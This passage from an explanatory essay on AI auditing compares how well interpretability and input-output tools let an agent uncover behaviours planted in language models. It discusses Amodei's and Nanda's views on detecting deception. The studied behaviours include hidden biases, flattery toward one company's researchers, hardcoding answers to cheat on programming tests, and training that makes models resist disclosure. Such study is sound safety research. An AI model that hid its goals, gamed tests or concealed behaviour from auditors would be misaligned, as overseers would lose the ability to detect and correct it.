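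| How the model learned the behaviour | Method against revealing it | Average effect of activation tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 percentage points better |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Models in the last row were the hardest to investigate. The average success rate on them, across all the tools, was 22.2%.

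The average rates hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent recognised excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models it recognised a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Ten independent runs would all fail about 1% of the time if each had a 35.5% chance of success, but about 52% of the time if each had a 1 in 16 chance. As with code, repeating the same kind of search soon finds the easy problems but misses most of the hard ones.

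A sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success rate at identifying a bias against regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because it revealed features related to AI policy, which prompted the agent to ask about the subject. Two tools that used only inputs and outputs reached 15 in 16 on the same models. None of the activation tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Like many vulnerabilities, this behaviour appeared only in response to inputs that most people would never send.

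The agent sometimes failed to use helpful evidence. In models that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder found features linked to the format of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code without testing for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues note that better agents may make better use of such evidence. Theirs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed.

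Auditing agents can run far more evaluations than people can, but they still depend on good tools, according to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026).

These results don't confirm that people or AI systems find fewer problems in networks than in code. The success rates of 22% to 58% overlap with those of the code reviewers, who found between 3% and 68% of particular flaws, and the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Code reviewers had to point to the flaw, whereas the agent had ten guesses. Every model also had something to find, and the agent always had to guess, so it never reported that a model had no problems.

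A rough calculation still shows how much such a search could prove. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who would find it 58% of the time reports nothing. The chance then falls to 30%. If the investigator would find it only 22% of the time, the chance falls to 44%.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, while a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results on planted behaviours vary with the training method and may not carry over to natural ones.

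The comparison between kinds of tool may not carry over to commercial models either. A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that methods based on outputs do well in research because the models studied have had little training to make their answers seem friendly. Companies put much more effort into how their models come across, so a commercial model's internals might reveal more than its answers. Activation tools did poorly on the models with the strongest training against disclosure, which is some evidence against this, but that training was still slight compared with a commercial model's.

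### How much assurance can interpretability give?

Amodei's essay is the more hopeful of two influential views from 2025. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

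Amodei bases this on how quickly the field has moved. A year before he wrote, researchers could not trace the steps a model took to reach an answer, and by 2025 they could for some examples. He also argues that a model's outputs are a poor guide to whether it is deceptive, because asking it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He worries most that AI will become extremely powerful before the scan is ready.

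Nanda used to accept a similar argument, that only interpretability could reliably expose a deceptive AI, because the AI could say whatever people wanted to hear but would find its internal workings much harder to fake. He now thinks people who argue this way hold tests of a model's outputs to a stricter standard than interpretability. Even if models could not disguise their internals, superposition and errors in the tools would prevent very confident conclusions. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but proving that a model contains no deception circuit seems "incredibly hard" to him.

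He doesn't claim certainty. His forecast covers human researchers, and he says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. This reservation has become more important since he wrote, because AI systems now do a larger share of research.

Amodei and Nanda set different standards, so Amodei could reach his goal without refuting Nanda. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems. Nanda doubts that interpretability can be highly reliable, which he tentatively suggests would mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of a serious hidden problem. If a scan that detects 80% of such problems finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. With a scan that detects 99.9%, it falls to about 0.1%. The first scan would be very useful for deciding where to investigate further, but a clean result from it would be a poor reason on its own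 to trust a powerful model.

A commenter on Nanda's essay proposed a way to avoid proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, which might contain a deception circuit. The reply was that current descriptions of features can let through much that nobody understands, and that combining many parts which make sense separately might have unexpected results. The flaw in OpenBSD's networking code arose this way, from two faults that each seemed harmless.

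Nanda still sees interpretability as useful. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and giving it staged opportunities to misbehave. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

Combining methods helps only if they miss different problems. If tests of a model's outputs catch 80% of hidden problems, an internal inspection that catches 30% of the rest leaves 14% undetected, while one that catches only problems the tests also catch leaves 20%. Nanda expects interpretability to catch some problems that other methods miss. AuditBench's results support this only modestly, since the activation tools mostly revealed behaviours that the best input-and-output tools also found.

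By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had reached a position close to Nanda's. They recommend interpretability as one of several layers of defence and don't regard it as a guarantee of safety by itself. They note that researchers have hardly tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.
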